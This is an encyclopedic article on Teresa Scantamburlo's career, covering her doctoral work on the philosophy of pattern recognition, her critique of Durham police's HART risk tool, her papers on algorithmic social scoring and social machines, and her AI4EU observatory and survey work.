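# Teresa Scantamburlo: career and work on machine learning and AI ethics

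## Doctoral work in Venice on the philosophy of pattern recognition, to 2016

Teresa Scantamburlo is an Italian researcher with a background in philosophy and computer science. She studies how institutions use machine learning to make decisions about people, and how Europe governs that use. According to *Teresa Scantamburlo*, her speaker page for the Trieste Next science festival, she does research in computer science at the University of Trieste. Her post there is the Generali Chair in Responsible and Sustainable AI. Before that she spent most of her career in Venice. She took her doctorate at Ca' Foscari University, stayed on for postdoctoral work, moved to the University of Bristol, and then returned to Venice to work at the European Centre for Living Technology, which studies complex systems. According to Ca' Foscari University's *Short biography*, she was then an assistant professor,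 her last post before Trieste.

Scantamburlo had a bachelor's in computer science and a master's in computer science for the humanities, both from Ca' Foscari, before her doctorate in computer science, which Marcello Pelillo, a computer scientist there, supervised. She also had training in philosophy, and in the thesis acknowledgments she thanks Carmelo Vigna for supporting it. Her thesis, *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research* (2014), is dated November 2013, and she defended it on 18 March 2014. Part of it came out of a research visit to Cardiff in 2012, where she worked with Ulrike Hahn and Todd Bailey on how people sort things into categories. Throughout the thesis, she complains that the founders of pattern recognition argued freely about philosophy but their successors stopped.

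### Classifiers and induction

Pattern recognition is the study of how machines find regularities in data, and it overlaps heavily with machine learning. A common example is a table of 150 iris flowers that lists the length and width of each flower's petals and sepals. These four measurements are the flower's *features*. Each flower also belongs to one of three species, and the species name is its *label*. A *classifier* is a program that uses an item's features to assign it to a category.

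Programmers seldom write a classifier's rules by hand. In supervised learning, they supply labeled examples, an algorithm fits a rule to them, and the programmers count the rule's mistakes on other items. In unsupervised learning, or clustering, the algorithm groups unlabeled items by their features.

Either way, the program generalizes from a finite number of cases to cases nobody has checked. Philosophers call this step *induction*. In deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If all people are mortal and Ada is a person, then Ada is mortal. Induction offers no such guarantee, since the next small-petalled flower may belong to a different species even if the last hundred all belonged to the same one. David Hume asked what could justify the inference at all.

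Scantamburlo does not try to solve Hume's problem of induction. She uses the history of the word "induction" to separate two fields that many researchers treat as one. Since Francis Bacon, induction has meant a method of collecting observations, repeating experiments and inferring a law. Aristotle also used the word for the mind's grasp of a general form in particular things. She ties machine learning to Bacon's sense, because it studies how a rule is learned from training, and pattern recognition to Aristotle's, because recognizing that a thing belongs to a kind need not involve learning. Her example is the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new item the label of the most similar known item. The example is slightly awkward, since the known items work as a training set and the answers tend to improve as it grows. She offers the distinction "in very informal terms", and little in the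 rest of the thesis depends on it.

In her account, pattern recognition broke away from artificial intelligence around 1970, with its own journal and conferences. She still considers it conceptually fundamental to AI, because all thinking needs categories.

### Science or engineering?

Whether pattern recognition counts as science was a sensitive question in the field. Theo Pavlidis, one of its founders, held that it is engineering. In his view, its practitioners build machines that read documents and count blood cells, and looking for general techniques that solve every problem is futile. Satosi Watanabe had taken a much wider view. He defined pattern recognition as the mental act of seeing one thing in many, and considered psychology and philosophy as much a part of the subject as statistics. By the time of the thesis, the engineering view had won, mostly without a debate.

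Scantamburlo draws on two philosophers to argue that the opposition is based on an inaccurate view of both sides. Mario Bunge divided technological theories into substantive and operative ones. A substantive theory applies existing science, as when engineers use the theory of gravitation to plan a space launch. An operative theory, such as queueing theory, starts from a practical problem and concerns action itself. Operative theories involve idealization and prediction and can be tested, much like scientific theories.

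Her main example from pattern recognition is kernel methods. No straight line separates a ring of points from the points inside it, but a flat surface may separate them after they are all mapped into a space with more dimensions. A kernel is a function that calculates dot products in the larger space directly from the original points, without computing the mapping. Researchers devised this theory to solve classification problems and did not take it from an existing natural science.

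Larry Laudan described science as problem-solving. He distinguished *empirical* problems, which are things about the world that seem odd and need explaining, from *conceptual* problems, which are faults in theories, such as an internal contradiction or a conflict with another accepted theory. An empirical problem only has to seem factual. Early members of the Royal Society studied the properties of sea serpents because sailors had reported them. A solution doesn't have to be true either, since Ptolemy's epicycles solved the problem of the planets' backward motion. Scantamburlo finds the same attitude in pattern recognition, where researchers use evolutionary game theory to cluster data and don't care whether it explains how anyone recognizes a pattern.

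This argument works well against a strict separation of science and engineering, but it is weaker as a case for calling pattern recognition a science. If whatever an engineer takes to be a state of affairs counts as an empirical problem, most engineering qualifies as science, and the label means little. Scantamburlo partly concedes this two chapters later, where she observes that pattern recognition researchers pay less attention than psychologists to why a technique succeeds or fails. She also barely discussed Laudan's conceptual problems and listed them as future work, then returned to them in 2021, using fairness as the case.

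The chapter began as joint work with Pelillo and Viola Schiaffonati, a philosopher of computing at the Politecnico di Milano. They presented it in Paris as *Computer Science between Science and Technology* (Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati, 2013) and developed it into a journal article, *Pattern recognition between science and engineering* (Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati, 2015), whose subtitle calls the whole dispute a red herring. The article adds reflections on what progress means in the field. Pelillo (2015), in *Special Issue on Philosophical Aspects of Pattern Recognition*, traces the old opposition to the assumption that science aims at truth and engineering at use, and mentions closing speculations on how to evaluate performance. That question has more bite than the one about labels: if a method's worth depends on its use, a score on a standard data set can't settle it.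 (Pelillo edited the special issue in which the article appeared.)

### Four ways of sorting things

The third chapter of the thesis, the one with the Cardiff connection, is about unsupervised categorization, which psychologists study in people and computer scientists build algorithms to perform. Scantamburlo tested two psychological models on material from computer science and two clustering algorithms on material from psychology.

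In the *generalized context model*, people remember examples and judge a new item by its similarity to them. Similarity falls with distance d as exp(−a·dᵖ), where a sets how fast it falls and p sets the shape of the curve. Leaving aside parameters for bias and memory, the probability that an item belongs to a category is its total similarity to the remembered examples in that category, divided by its total similarity to all remembered examples.

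John Anderson's *rational model* treats categories as a means of predicting features that one has not yet observed. It is Bayesian, so it weighs how well an item's features fit a category against a prior probability. For a category that already holds nₖ of the n items sorted so far, the prior is

P(k) = c·nₖ / ((1 − c) + c·n)

A new item is therefore more likely to join a large category than a small one, and the remaining probability is that of opening a new category. At c = 1/3, the value in the thesis, that probability is 2/(n + 2), or one in six after ten items. Scantamburlo ran one version of the model with "local MAP", which places items one at a time and never revises, and another with Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly reassigns each item based on the current placement of all the others.

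The clustering algorithm *k-means* requires the number of clusters in advance. It assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest average, recomputes the averages and repeats. *Dominant sets* starts from a table A of similarities between pairs of items and searches for non-negative membership weights x, summing to 1, that maximize xᵀAx. This picks out a group whose members closely resemble one another. The search uses an equation from evolutionary game theory in which an item gains weight when its similarity to the current group is above average. The algorithm then removes the group and repeats the search on the remaining items.

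The two data sets from computer science were Iris and Jain, which has 373 points in two dimensions and two clusters. The error is the share of items placed in the wrong group, according to a reference partition.

| Method | Iris | Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant sets | 0.033 | 0.383 |
| k-means | 0.174 | 0.217 |
| Generalized context model | 0.140 | 0.034 |
| Rational model, local MAP | 0.333 | 0.261 |
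| Rational model, Gibbs sampling | 0.267 | 0.491 |

These results don't rank the models fairly, because some received more information than others. The generalized context model clearly scored highest on Jain, but its unsupervised version has to search through possible groupings and was too slow for hundreds of items. Scantamburlo therefore gave it one labelled item per group, and she also used a different value of a for each data set. She reports that the choice of labelled items mattered more than the parameters. K-means received the correct number of clusters, while the rational model received neither labels nor a cluster count. The good result for dominant sets on Iris came from a special hierarchical version.

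On Jain, local MAP put every point into a single group, so its error of 0.261 is the share of points in the smaller cluster. Dominant sets and Gibbs sampling both had higher errors, so they did worse than not clustering at all. On Iris, local MAP found one species and merged the other two, which gave an error of exactly one third. Gibbs sampling did the opposite, splitting the reference groups into smaller ones.

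The material from psychology was nine small arrangements of dots, which Emmanuel Pothos and colleagues had designed and shown to volunteers. They measured how "intuitive" an arrangement was by counting the people who chose the most popular grouping. A good model should handle the intuitive arrangements more easily than the others. Scantamburlo ran the two clustering algorithms 20 times and compared their results with those that Pothos and colleagues had published for the psychological models. No method reproduced the order of intuitiveness found among the volunteers. People agreed far more about an arrangement with five clusters than about any other, but dominant sets and the generalized context model handled it no better than several of the other arrangements.

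The comparison is too limited to rank the models, because it used two data sets, included only three runs for the psychological models and gave the models unequal help. Scantamburlo presents it as practice in the habits of both fields. She goes further on one point, suggesting that the slowness of the unsupervised model "in a sense" falsified some psychologists' view that there is no real difference between categorizing with and without a teacher. That conclusion seems hasty, because a slow algorithm shows that one implementation doesn't scale and leaves open how minds categorize. Her more modest advice, that psychologists should try their models on larger data and measure the running time, is more convincing.

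### Is the field mature?

In *How Mature Is the Field of Machine Learning?*, Pelillo and Scantamburlo (2013) used Thomas Kuhn's idea of a *paradigm* to ask whether their own discipline was mature. The last chapter of the thesis grew out of that paper. Kuhn held that a science spends most of its time in "normal" periods, when researchers share a paradigm and solve the puzzles it leaves them. When important puzzles resist solution, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm, and after a crisis a new one replaces it. On this account, having a paradigm is a sign of maturity whether or not a science has good experiments, so Aristotle's physics was as mature as today's.

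Kuhn used the word "paradigm" loosely and later separated two senses. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an achievement that others use as a model, like Newton's mechanics. In the broad sense, it is a shared outlook, including formulas that everybody takes for granted and beliefs about what the world is like. Neural networks and kernel methods clearly count as paradigms in the narrow sense, since each founded a tradition. Nello Cristianini, who later became Scantamburlo's co-author at Bristol, studied AI along these Kuhnian lines in *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*.

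Pelillo and Scantamburlo addressed the broad sense. They argued that pattern recognition researchers share the habit of describing every object as a list of features, and that this habit rests on *essentialism*, the doctrine that things belong to a kind because of some essential properties. Other sciences advanced by dropping it. Darwin rejected the idea that species are fixed. Physicists after Einstein defined quantities by how one measures them. In psychology, Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory replaced the idea that a category needs a property common to all its members.

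The alternative is to compare objects directly with each other and base categories on similarity. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance from A to C is never greater than the distance through B. Similarity judgments can violate this rule. A centaur resembles both a man and a horse, but a man and a horse do not resemble each other. Many standard geometric methods fail when the rule is violated.

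They concluded that the field is mature in both senses and shows signs of a shift towards similarity-based methods. They admitted that the new approach was "far from seriously challenging the traditional paradigm", because its techniques were scattered and lacked a common theory. Pelillo had a stake in the outcome because he had coordinated an EU project on similarity-based pattern recognition and co-invented dominant sets.

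The argument is weakest where it moves from features to essences. A programmer can measure petals because they are easy to measure, without believing that petal length makes an iris what it is. William James, whom the thesis quotes against essentialism, thought that which property counts as essential depends on the occasion, and choosing features to suit a task is much the same idea. Šekrst and Skansi, in *Machine learning and essentialism*, accept the connection only for some kinds of machine learning, and often not for deep learning. The deep networks that came to dominate the field in the following years learn their own features from data but still represent things as vectors. These networks, more than the methods Pelillo and Scantamburlo had in mind, displaced hand-picked features. Pelillo and Scantamburlo were also uneasy about Kuhn's requirement that a field have a single paradigm at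 a time, which theirs had never met, and thought that Laudan's or Imre Lakatos's account might suit it better.

### Towards decisions about people

The items in the thesis experiment are flowers and dots. From 2015 Scantamburlo wrote about machine learning as a part of human decisions, beginning with an article, *Machine learning in decisional process*, in the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's computers-and-society group. In September 2016 she and Pelillo taught a tutorial, *Philosophy Meets Machine Learning: From Epistemology to Ethics* (Pelillo and Scantamburlo, 2016), at a machine-learning conference in Riva del Garda. The ethics half covered privacy and fairness.

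Three months later the two of them held a workshop at the European Centre for Living Technology. The announcement by its sponsor, the IEEE SMC Society, *The Human Use of Machine Learning* (2016), lists fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy among the topics. The title adapts Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings*, and the organizers' motto was Wiener's 1954 warning against letting a machine decide our conduct before we have examined how it works. On 16 December Krishna Gummadi compared discrimination in human and machine decisions, Katherine Strandburg spoke on the value of explanation, and Michael Veale asked whether and how public values get into public-sector systems. Lucia Sommerer gave a legal assessment of predictive policing.

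## Bristol: police risk scores and social machines, about 2017 to 2021

Scantamburlo's publications give only rough dates for her Bristol post. In December 2016 she was still running a workshop in Venice. Her papers from 2018 and 2019 list the University of Bristol as her address, and by June 2021 she was back in Venice. At Bristol she worked with Nello Cristianini on ThinkBIG, a big-data project, and both were supported by its European Research Council Advanced Grant. Her page at Ca' Foscari University of Venice lists a talk on the ethical and social challenges of AI at the project's June 2018 workshop in Windsor.

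Much of her work in Bristol was about the scores that institutions assign to people. She studied one police tool closely, then turned to systems that use scores to influence how whole populations behave.

### Trust and the ability to distrust

In *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini ask what would make it legitimate for a machine to help decide whether someone goes free. Andrew Charlesworth is a legal scholar at Bristol. Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2019.

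The chapter starts from the fact that nobody reviews most official decisions. A custody officer's decision about whether to release a suspect, for example, is usually final. The legitimacy of the system therefore depends partly on trust: people need rational grounds to believe that officials have absorbed principles such as equality before the law. It also depends on what the chapter calls distrust, meaning a real ability to question a decision and have someone examine it, which requires transparency and accountability. Machine learning threatens both trust and distrust because the algorithm extracts its rules from examples. Nothing guarantees that those rules respect equality before the law, and often nobody can read them.

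The idea that a system should make room for distrust is a good one, but the account is thin as a theory of trust, and the chapter concedes that it can't do justice to the social-science literature. It also doesn't consistently distinguish between a system that is legitimate and one that the public perceives as legitimate. With good publicity, a police force's bad tool could be perceived as legitimate.

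To make the idea usable, Scantamburlo and her co-authors propose four benchmarks: accuracy; fairness and equal treatment; transparency and accountability; and privacy and free expression. They test these benchmarks on a real classifier.

### The Harm Assessment Risk Tool

Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north of England, developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with the University of Cambridge and launched it in May 2017. HART classes people under arrest as "high risk" if it predicts that they will commit a serious offence within two years, "moderate risk" if it predicts only a non-serious offence in that time, and "low risk" if it predicts none.

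Suspects forecast to be moderate risk could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme, but those forecast to be high risk could not. Suspects who completed the programme avoided prosecution.

HART learned from 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012, each with 34 features. Most features describe the suspect's criminal record, such as age at first violent offence or years since the last drug offence. The rest include age, gender, the number of police intelligence reports on the person, and two features based on the home postcode.

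HART uses a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees. A decision tree is a series of if-then questions that leads to a label. The first question might be whether a suspect is under 19, and the next whether they have a violent offence on record. Each tree is built from a random sample of the cases and a random subset of the features. HART has 509 trees, each of which produces one label, and the most common label becomes the forecast. The margin can be tiny. For one suspect, 198 trees gave "low", 196 "moderate" and 115 "high".

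The developers also had to decide which mistakes to avoid. They called underestimating a suspect's risk a "dangerous error" and overestimating it a "cautious error". With senior officers, they tuned HART to make about two cautious errors for every dangerous one. One way to do this is to make serious outcomes more common in the training data than they are in reality. In the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, Geoffrey Barnes, one of the developers, presents this control over errors as the real power of machine learning. Scantamburlo and colleagues stress that the balance between errors is a policy choice, since data cannot settle how many people should lose the chance of rehabilitation to prevent one serious crime.

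The chapter describes the labels in terms of offences that people commit, and does not discuss the further problem that the police can only record arrests. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), which two of HART's developers co-wrote, describes the officers' parallel forecasts as predictions of future arrests. A burglar whom nobody catches therefore counts as low risk, while an innocent person whom the police arrest for rape and then release counts as high risk.

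### How accurate was it?

Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, tested HART on 14,882 custody events from 2013 that had not been used to train it. The table gives the results as percentages of all events, with small discrepancies from rounding.

| | Forecast high | Forecast moderate | Forecast low | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actually high | 6.26 | 4.88 | 0.73 | 11.86 |
| Actually moderate | 10.01 | 32.53 | 5.81 | 48.35 |
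| Actually low | 2.23 | 13.55 | 24.02 | 39.79 |
| All outcomes | 18.49 | 50.95 | 30.55 | 100 |

The correct forecasts lie on the diagonal and add up to 62.8%. Before this test, the developers had estimated an accuracy of 68.5% by checking each tree against the training cases left out of its random sample.

The drop was much larger for the high-risk group. HART detected 52.75% of the people who turned out to be high risk (6.26 out of 11.86), down from an estimated 72.6%. Only 33.83% of the people it forecast as high risk turned out to be so (6.26 out of 18.49), down from 48.5%. So two out of three people with the most damaging label did not go on to commit a serious offence, as far as the police knew.

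Scantamburlo and her co-authors suggest that the population had changed, since serious crime became more frequent between 2013 and 2015. A classifier's past performance is evidence of its future performance only if the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. They compare the problem to trying out a pregnancy test on teenagers and then using it on middle-aged women.

Is 62.8% any good? The chapter compares it with a guesser that hands out the three labels at random, in the proportions in which they actually occur. The guesser is right when its label happens to match the outcome, which has a probability of

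0.1186² + 0.4835² + 0.3979² ≈ 0.41

HART clearly beats the 41% baseline, but that baseline is weak. A program that always answered "moderate" would score 48.35%, which cuts HART's lead from 22 points to about 14. That program would also miss every high-risk suspect. HART is designed to give up some accuracy to avoid that kind of mistake, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of what the police wanted from it.

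The BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported much higher accuracy in May 2017, 98% for low-risk forecasts and 88% for high-risk forecasts. Scantamburlo and colleagues traced the 98% to the rate of "very dangerous errors", which are people forecast as low risk who go on to commit a serious offence. They made up 2.38% of low-risk forecasts, so about 98% of the people in that group committed no *serious* offence. But "low risk" was supposed to mean no offence at all, and another 19% of the group committed a lesser one, so the low-risk forecasts were right 78.6% of the time.

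The 88% appears to come from the same mistake. Of the people forecast as high risk, 12.06% committed no offence, so 88% committed an offence of some kind, although only about a third committed a serious one. The 98% is not very impressive either. Only 11.86% of all suspects went on to commit a serious offence, so a program that labelled everybody "low risk" would score 88% by the same measure.

### Fairness, transparency and privacy

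The chapter describes several fairness metrics, which compare how a classifier treats different groups, and notes that no method can satisfy all of them at once. It draws no conclusion about fairness. Any of the metrics would require results broken down by group, which the validation study of HART did not provide.

The chapter can examine the use of postcodes. One of the two features is the first part of the suspect's postcode, and the other is a code from Mosaic, a product from the credit agency Experian that sorts households into social types for marketing. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* lists some of these types, including "Asian Heritage", "Disconnected Youth" and "Low Income Workers". The worry is a feedback loop. If the police watch high-risk neighbourhoods more closely, they make more arrests there, and the next version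 of the model rates those neighbourhoods as even riskier.

HART's developers acknowledged the risk of a loop and said they might remove one of the postcode features. Their main reply, in evidence to Parliament that the BBC quoted, was that living in a given postcode has "no direct impact on the result", because the model combines it with all the other features in thousands of ways. That is true of almost any feature in a random forest, and it doesn't answer the objection. There is only a reason to include postcodes if they sometimes change a forecast, in which case two people with the same record can get different forecasts because of where they live.

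Transparency is even harder to achieve. HART contains nearly 4.5 million decision points by the chapter's count, and a suspect would still not understand the forecast if Durham published them all. Publishing the features might also help people game the system. The chapter reviews partial remedies, such as a separate program that produces a simplified explanation, or a display of similar past cases. Cryptographic methods can also prove that a program followed a stated policy without revealing its code. European data protection law also gives people the right to see their own data and, for some automated decisions, to have a human intervene.

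According to Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Durham*, Urwin answered the black-box objection in December 2017 by telling a parliamentary committee that the human mind is a black box too. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks that officers' reasons are transparent, but it has less force against the chapter's argument, which is about being able to challenge a decision. A lawyer can ask an officer for reasons, test them against the evidence and catch a contradiction, but nobody can question the model's 509 decision trees in this way.

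The discussion of the fourth benchmark turns to a case outside Durham, since HART mostly used records that the police already held. In New Orleans, police used software from the company Palantir to link people to gang members through their criminal histories and social media activity. People who know that their posts may be used in a risk score may censor themselves, so a privacy problem becomes a free expression problem too. The technical remedies in this part of the chapter seem less relevant. One of them, *differential privacy*, adds randomness to the answers to database queries, so that any answer is almost equally likely whether or not a given person is in the database. This protects people whose records are used to train a model, but it does little for a suspect in custody, whom the police have to identify to score.

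Scantamburlo and her co-authors conclude that systems that could harm people's rights deserve much more regulatory scrutiny than systems that classify objects. They don't say what score on each benchmark would be good enough, or whether HART passed. Oswald and colleagues are both more permissive and more restrictive. They would allow police forces to use unproven algorithms in controlled, time-limited trials, and they supplied a checklist for these trials, ALGO-CARE, which the chapter welcomes. They would also keep algorithms out of some decisions altogether, because the stakes for the individual and society are too high.

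### What became of HART

When the chapter came out, nobody knew whether HART made better forecasts than the officers who used it. Officers had been making their own forecasts alongside it, and in early results the two sets of forecasts agreed only 55.5% of the time. Officers avoided the extremes and chose "moderate" in 61.4% of cases.

In January 2022, Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported on a two-year follow-up of people taken into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Thompson also reports that HART identified 89.8% of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, and the officers 81.2%. That is hard to reconcile with the 52.75% in the validation study, or with the officers' reluctance to call anyone high risk, so it may be another garbled statistic.

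Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, called HART's 53.8% accuracy no better than flipping a coin. But HART chose among three labels, so random guessing would probably score closer to 40%. Still, HART's accuracy had fallen another nine points since the 2013 test and was less than two points higher than the officers'.

By then Durham had stopped using HART, which it dropped in September 2020, according to Thompson, because of the resources needed to keep refining the model to meet ethical and legal standards. Fair Trials dates its use from 2016 to 2021 and obtained figures showing 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people, of which 3,292 came out as high risk. (The figures for the three labels add up to 400 more than the total.) Durham's reason for stopping supports the chapter's case for scrutiny, but it also shows that scrutiny takes resources. Police forces buy these tools to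 save money, and may not save any if the tools need constant checking.

### Social machines

HART scored one suspect at a time and left the decision to an officer. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) consider what would happen if scores covered a whole society and software handed out rewards and penalties. They were responding to the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who proposed in 2013 that governments learn from Uber, where passengers rate drivers, drivers with poor ratings lose their work, and service improves without inspectors.

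A *social machine* is a system in which people and software carry out a process that the software coordinates. Cristianini and Scantamburlo use the term more broadly, to include assembly lines and post offices. The people in the machine, whom they call participants, each do a small task and need not know what the whole is for. A designer may tell them what to do, as on an assembly line, or they may pursue their own goals under rules that turn their choices into something useful to somebody else.

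Their best example is the ESP game, an online game that showed two strangers the same picture and gave them points for typing the same word. The players could not communicate, so the best strategy was to type the most obvious description. The game produced a huge set of labelled images as a by-product. The inventors estimated that 5,000 players could label over 400 million images in a month.

Cristianini and Scantamburlo call a social machine *autonomous* if it pursues a goal and none of its participants can control it. YouTube's recommender system is an example. Viewers pick videos for their own reasons, and the system uses what it learns from their clicks to keep people watching.

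Such a system can steer its participants much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. It measures their behaviour, compares it with a target and raises or lowers their scores. If the score affects people's access to work or credit, they adjust their behaviour. Sociologists call this *reactivity*, and it doesn't always produce what the designers intended. Universities responded to league tables by hiring managers to improve their rank. Some Uber drivers put up with abusive passengers because they feared a bad review.

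The paper also looks at governments. The Chinese county of Suining gave each citizen 1,000 points and deducted 50 for a drunk-driving conviction or 35 for having a child without permission. It sorted people into classes from A to D, with better access to jobs for those at the top, but dropped the classes after criticism in state media. When the paper was written, China's national system relied on blacklists, not the single score for every citizen that many Western commentators described. No algorithm generated the penalties automatically, so Cristianini and Scantamburlo don't count the system as an autonomous social machine, although O'Reilly's proposal would be one.

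They fear that if a person's score depends partly on their friends' scores, people will avoid anyone with a low score, which will push that score lower still. Combining many separate scores into one makes such loops more likely and harder to foresee. They also fear that bonuses for the top 10% will create endless competition. The paper gives the example of academics, who publish more and more papers because institutions count them.

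Other fears would remain even if the system worked perfectly. Whoever sets the formula has power over everyone in the database, even if the system looks decentralized. If the formula is public, people will game it, and if it is secret, they can't work out how to improve their position. People may also start to judge themselves and others by the score. Some Chinese dating sites already encouraged users to display their credit scores.

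Cristianini and Scantamburlo's most original worry is what they call "gravitational pull". Joining a scoring scheme may be voluntary at first, but each new member makes it harder to stay out. Eventually nobody can realistically leave, even if most people would have preferred that the scheme had never started. They thought a European government was unlikely to set up such a system openly, and that one was more likely to grow out of a national ID scheme or a professional register. The mechanism is plausible, and being online has become compulsory in roughly this way, but as a forecast about social scoring it remains a conjecture. They present the paper more as a set of urgent questions than as answers.

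### Who is in control?

In a more theoretical paper, *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (2021), Cristianini, Scantamburlo and the philosopher James Ladyman argue that social machines are themselves a successful form of AI. Engineers had struggled to write programs that could judge what a video is about or what an antique is worth. The platforms got around this by collecting the judgments of millions of users. On this view, the intelligence lies in the interaction between the algorithm and the users, not in either alone.

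The paper's argument depends on a broad definition of an agent as anything that can choose among actions that affect its environment. An agent has a goal if its choices do better than random at bringing about some outcome. Its purpose is the net effect of what it does, an idea from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. These definitions let the three of them discuss a platform's goals without crediting it with a mind, and they direct regulators to what a platform does instead of what its owners say it is for. But defining purpose by effects means that a system can never fail at its purpose. If a news feed spreads hoaxes, spreading hoaxes is part of its purpose, which makes it difficult to say that something has gone wrong.

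A platform's goals can conflict with those of its users. A bidder on eBay wants to pay as little as possible and to hide how much they would pay, while the auction as a whole finds the person willing to pay the most. Auctions are a rare case in which designers know how to write rules that produce the result they want. Cristianini and colleagues note that no general method exists for designing such rules, so a company that wanted to rid its network of outrageous content might not know which incentives to change.

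They then ask who is responsible for what such a system does if neither its users nor its designers control it. Their 2021 view of control seems to conflict with the 2019 paper, in which whoever sets the rules has the power to steer everyone else. Both can be true if the owner chooses the system's goal but can't predict how the system will pursue it. YouTube's managers, for example, can tell the system to maximize viewing time without knowing which videos it will promote. But the owner is then still responsible for choosing the goal, and for continuing to run a system that nobody can steer. They address the second point only by asking whether it is reasonable to let such an agent operate at all.

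## The European Centre for Living Technology, AI4EU and a survey of European opinion, 2019 to 2025

By September 2019 Scantamburlo was presenting work under the name of the European Centre for Living Technology, a research centre at Ca' Foscari University. Living technology has some of the useful properties of living things, such as the ability to adapt and organize itself. Most of her work there came out of AI4EU, a project to build a shared online platform where European researchers and companies could find AI tools, data and expertise. AI4EU started in January 2019 with funding from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. In her conference slides, *The AI4EU Observatory on Society and AI*, Scantamburlo (2019) counted 79 partners in 21 countries.

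### The Observatory and its working groups

Scantamburlo co-founded AI4EU's Observatory on Society and AI in 2019 and led it with Atia Cortés of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It covered the ethical, legal, socio-economic and cultural issues of AI. *Ethical Observatory Report* (Cortés and Scantamburlo, 2021) lists 22 of the many European organizations already working on these issues and warns that such centres can become isolated and self-referential. The Observatory was meant to connect them and to explain the issues to the public in simple language.

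By October 2021 it had published 119 items: 56 articles, 26 summaries of reports, and 37 entries for research centres and networks. Despite the broad remit, 94 dealt with society or ethics, and only four with economics. Cortés and Scantamburlo admit the output fell short of their expectations. They had planned to publish every week, but changes to the platform kept interrupting them, and few people sent in anything unprompted. When the team invited seven companies to answer questions about responsible innovation, three replied.

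The working groups, which Scantamburlo and the rest of the team coordinated from November 2020, were more productive. They had 23 volunteers, 15 of them from outside AI4EU. One group collected about 100 university courses on AI ethics from 19 countries, and another held a workshop on AI and cultural archives. The other two dealt with the EU's ethics guidelines and with public opinion.

The guidelines came from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published them in April 2019. They set seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including privacy, transparency and human oversight, and came with a draft checklist for organizations to try out. Scantamburlo contributed to this pilot, according to her page at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, and the expert group published a revised checklist, ALTAI, in 2020. One of the working groups then applied ALTAI to a Dutch bank's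 algorithm for scoring mortgage applicants. It also examined a self-driving shuttle project at the Politecnico di Milano, using the Commission's recommendations for driverless vehicles. (Scantamburlo later took up the same practical problem in a challenge on complying with the AI Act.)

In October 2021, the group used an online questionnaire to ask experts whether they had used the guidelines. Of the 254 people who started it, only half finished. In the preliminary results, 56% said they were familiar with the guidelines, and a fifth of those had used them, or about 11% of the total. Cortés and Scantamburlo had recruited partly through AI4EU and other EU-funded AI projects, so the share among AI developers in general was probably lower.

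### Do governments pay for "social good"?

Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022) used policy documents that the Observatory team had been collecting to study national AI strategies. *Investing in AI for social good* examines whether EU governments committed money to the socially beneficial AI they talked about. It distinguishes three meanings of "AI for social good": applications, such as estimating poverty in African villages from satellite images; ethical principles; and public policies. The study focused on policies and treated a stated budget as a sign that a government was serious.

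They selected 15 strategies, published between 2017 and 2019, that were official, available in English and from EU member states. In a word count, "public", "society", "education" and "services" were among the 30 most common terms. Two researchers then separately searched the strategies for investments that had a definite sum, came from the country itself and fell in the year of publication or later. Each researcher labelled the passages she found, and they then compared and merged their labels. This produced 49 passages from 11 countries, sorted under 18 labels and eight broader categories. The other four strategies contained no qualifying investment.

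Education was the largest category, with 12 passages from five countries. (The article also gives the number of countries as seven, but its table shows five.) Most of this money was for training workers and for higher education, with little for teaching ethics to computer scientists. Five strategies proposed an ethics committee to supervise AI, but none gave its cost. The Netherlands set aside €2.3 million for research on explainable, socially aware and responsible AI, and €18 million for a supercomputer. Foffano and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between words and actions.

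They may well be right, but the count is poor evidence. Denmark and the Netherlands account for 31 of the 49 passages, mainly because their strategies break spending down into small items. A Danish item of €930,000 counts as much as France's only item, €15 billion for vocational training. The French money was mainly for low-skilled jobseekers and unemployed young people, and had no particular connection to AI. Some passages also seem to break the study's own rules. One Dutch entry is an estimate of future EU research grants, and a Belgian one is a call for €1 billion that nobody had yet promised. The word count has a similar weakness, since "public" appears in "public sector" as well as in "public good". The finding about ethics committees is more solid because it doesn't depend on adding up unlike things.

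### The PAICE survey

The working group on public opinion spent the first half of 2021 designing a questionnaire, "Perceptions on AI by the Citizens of Europe" (PAICE). An Italian market research company emailed members of an online panel in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden, with quotas for age, gender and area of residence. Between 1 and 15 June 2021, 4,006 people aged 18 to 75 completed the questionnaire, about 500 in each country. It took them 20 minutes on average, and most questions used a five-point scale. The company removed people who answered too fast or contradicted themselves. Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues published the results in an IEEE journal in 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence across Europe*.

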